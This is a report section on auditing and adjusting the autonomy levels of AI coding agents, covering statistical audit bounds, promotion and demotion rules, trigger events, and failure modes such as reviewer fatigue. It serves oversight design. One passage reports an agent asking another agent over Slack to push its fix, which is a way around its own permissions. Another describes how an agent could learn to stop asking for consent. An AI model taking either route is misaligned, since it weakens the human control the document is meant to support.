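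For less severe flaws, a small team can get more information from each hour of auditing by using tasks with a known trap, as the SusVibes benchmark does. Suppose one ordinary change in 20 has a certain kind of trap, and the agent avoids it in 60 trials out of 60. The agent could still fall for the trap up to 4.9% of the time, which would put that flaw in at most about 0.24% of ordinary changes. Showing the same with ordinary changes would take about 1,200 clean audits. The method depends on a good estimate of how common the trap is, and it covers only the traps that somebody thought to include. It also exposes bad agents quickly, since an agent that falls for half of the traps will usually fail within the first two or three trials.

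A team can also use evidence from earlier audits, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends. In the earlier audit, the six-developer team found flaws in 3 of 100 ordinary changes. If the model has changed since, the team might give that evidence a third of its original weight and start from one flaw in 33 changes. After 60 clean audits, its estimate would be one flaw in 93 changes, or 1.1%, with an upper limit of 3.2%. Without the earlier evidence, the upper limit would be 4.9%. The one-third weight is a judgment, so the team should write it down before seeing the new results.

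These calculations also show a weakness in rules such as "a clean quarter". An agent that isolates 12 computers in a quarter without a mistake could still be wrong 22% of the time. A grant should state how many audited cases a promotion requires, not only how much time must pass.

### Different rules for promotion and demotion

A wrong promotion can release a flaw, while a wrong demotion mostly delays work. It therefore makes sense to promote slowly, with a person's consent, and to demote fast. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, write this as a formula for agents in professional work. An agent moves up on one skill only if all of these conditions hold:

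- people correct a smaller share of its work than they did three review periods earlier;
- that share is below a fixed limit;
- enough of the work passes a quality score, if the team has a reliable one;
- a person has authorized the promotion.

An agent is demoted automatically after a single sign of trouble, such as too many corrections or unfamiliar requests. Read literally, the promotion rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections, because it requires the correction rate to fall and a rate of zero cannot. Weber and Taneja, who work at the software company Pheo, ran a small pilot of their quality scoring but did not test the promotion rule.

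The number of flaws that should trigger a demotion depends on their severity. One flaw that exposes customer data is enough. Demoting an agent for every minor flaw would mostly mean reacting to chance. Suppose the company tolerates a 2% minor-flaw rate in some class of task and audits 50 changes a month. An agent at exactly that rate would have at least one flaw in 64% of months. If the company waits for four flaws in a month, it will wrongly demote this agent in only about 2% of months, and it will still catch an agent with a 10% flaw rate in three months out of four.

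### Events that call for a new decision

Some events make the old evidence irrelevant even if no flaw has appeared. The table is a proposal for the invoice company and shows which check should change after each event.

| Event | Why the old evidence falls short | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or a major harness update | The record belongs to the old version | Before merge, a person reads every change again until a new audit is complete. If the AI reviewer's model changed, the reviewer goes back to a trial. |
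| New tools or access, such as the customer database | The agent can do harm that nobody considered | While the agent works, a person approves each use of the new tool. |
| A new class of task | No record exists | Before the agent writes, a person agrees the plan and the security requirements, and before merge a person reads the whole change. |
| An escaped flaw | At least one check failed | A person reads every change in that class, and a test for the flaw becomes part of the merge gate. The team also searches the released code for the same flaw. |
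| More changes than people can read | The reviewed fraction has fallen | Changes that need a reader wait, or the owner formally accepts a higher level for that class. |

A new model is the most common of these events and takes the most work to handle. In its busy week, the company can do 40 human reviews but has 120 ordinary and 20 high-risk changes. If a person had to read all of them, 100 would have to wait. The company can avoid most of this delay by running the new model on past tasks before switching, or by switching one class of task at a time.

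New access also includes access to other agents. For example, an Anthropic agent used Slack to ask another agent to push its fix. Zeltser's rule is that an agent may not get another agent to do something it could not do itself, and that the system must enforce this.

After a flaw escapes, the owner should find out why before deciding how long to keep the lower level. Zeltser distinguishes three possibilities: the team misjudged the risk, a safeguard did not work, or the team had knowingly accepted the risk. In the last case, the old level may still be right if such flaws occur no more often than the team expected.

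### How the process goes wrong

Teams start to raise autonomy levels for their own sake. Osmani calls this "autonomy as status" and suggests praising people for choosing the right level rather than the highest. A company makes this worse if it publishes a ranking of teams by autonomy level or sets a target for the share of merges that nobody reads. An owner who has promised to meet such a target has little reason to lower an agent's level. Zeltser's metrics for the matrix help detect this, especially the number of renewals without recorded evidence and the time between a trigger event and the change in the agent's actual permissions.

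Several of the measures also improve when reviewers pay less attention. Tired reviewers make fewer corrections, intervene less often and report fewer flaws, and a rule that counts these declines as signs of competence will then raise the agent's level. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness in their own formula and recommend occasionally planting known errors. If a reviewer approves changes with obvious planted flaws, the team should exclude that reviewer's recent approvals from the agent's record. Osmani describes a related habit, "summary substitution", in which reviewers read the agent's summary of its work instead of the code.

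The risk is greater when software adjusts the level by itself. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to ask for consent from a developer's approvals and refusals. In a test with simulated developers and 11 file changes, Hedwig stopped to ask about all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to see. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instruction file, stopped for two. With a permissive developer, Hedwig stopped four times when it did not need to. Hedwig was set to ask fewer questions of simulated developers who approved at least 90% of actions. Anthropic reports that real users of Claude Code also approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a tired developer could teach such an agent to stop asking. Hedwig limits the damage by enforcing fixed rules, such as a ban on editing production settings, whatever the developer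 has approved before.

Finally, a team may use an agent's record on easy tasks to set its autonomy level for hard ones. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) avoids this by defining an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which it still reaches a chosen success rate. It approximates complexity by the number of steps in the work, but that number is a poor guide to security. The missing permission check in the upload feature is a single line, and the change to the storage service was also small. For security review, it is better to group tasks by what a mistake could expose.

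Suppose audits found no flaws in 300 of an agent's changes, 290 to help pages and 10 to access control. Together, these results suggest a flaw rate under 1%. For access control alone, the rate could be as high as 26%, so the record supports a higher autonomy level only for help pages.
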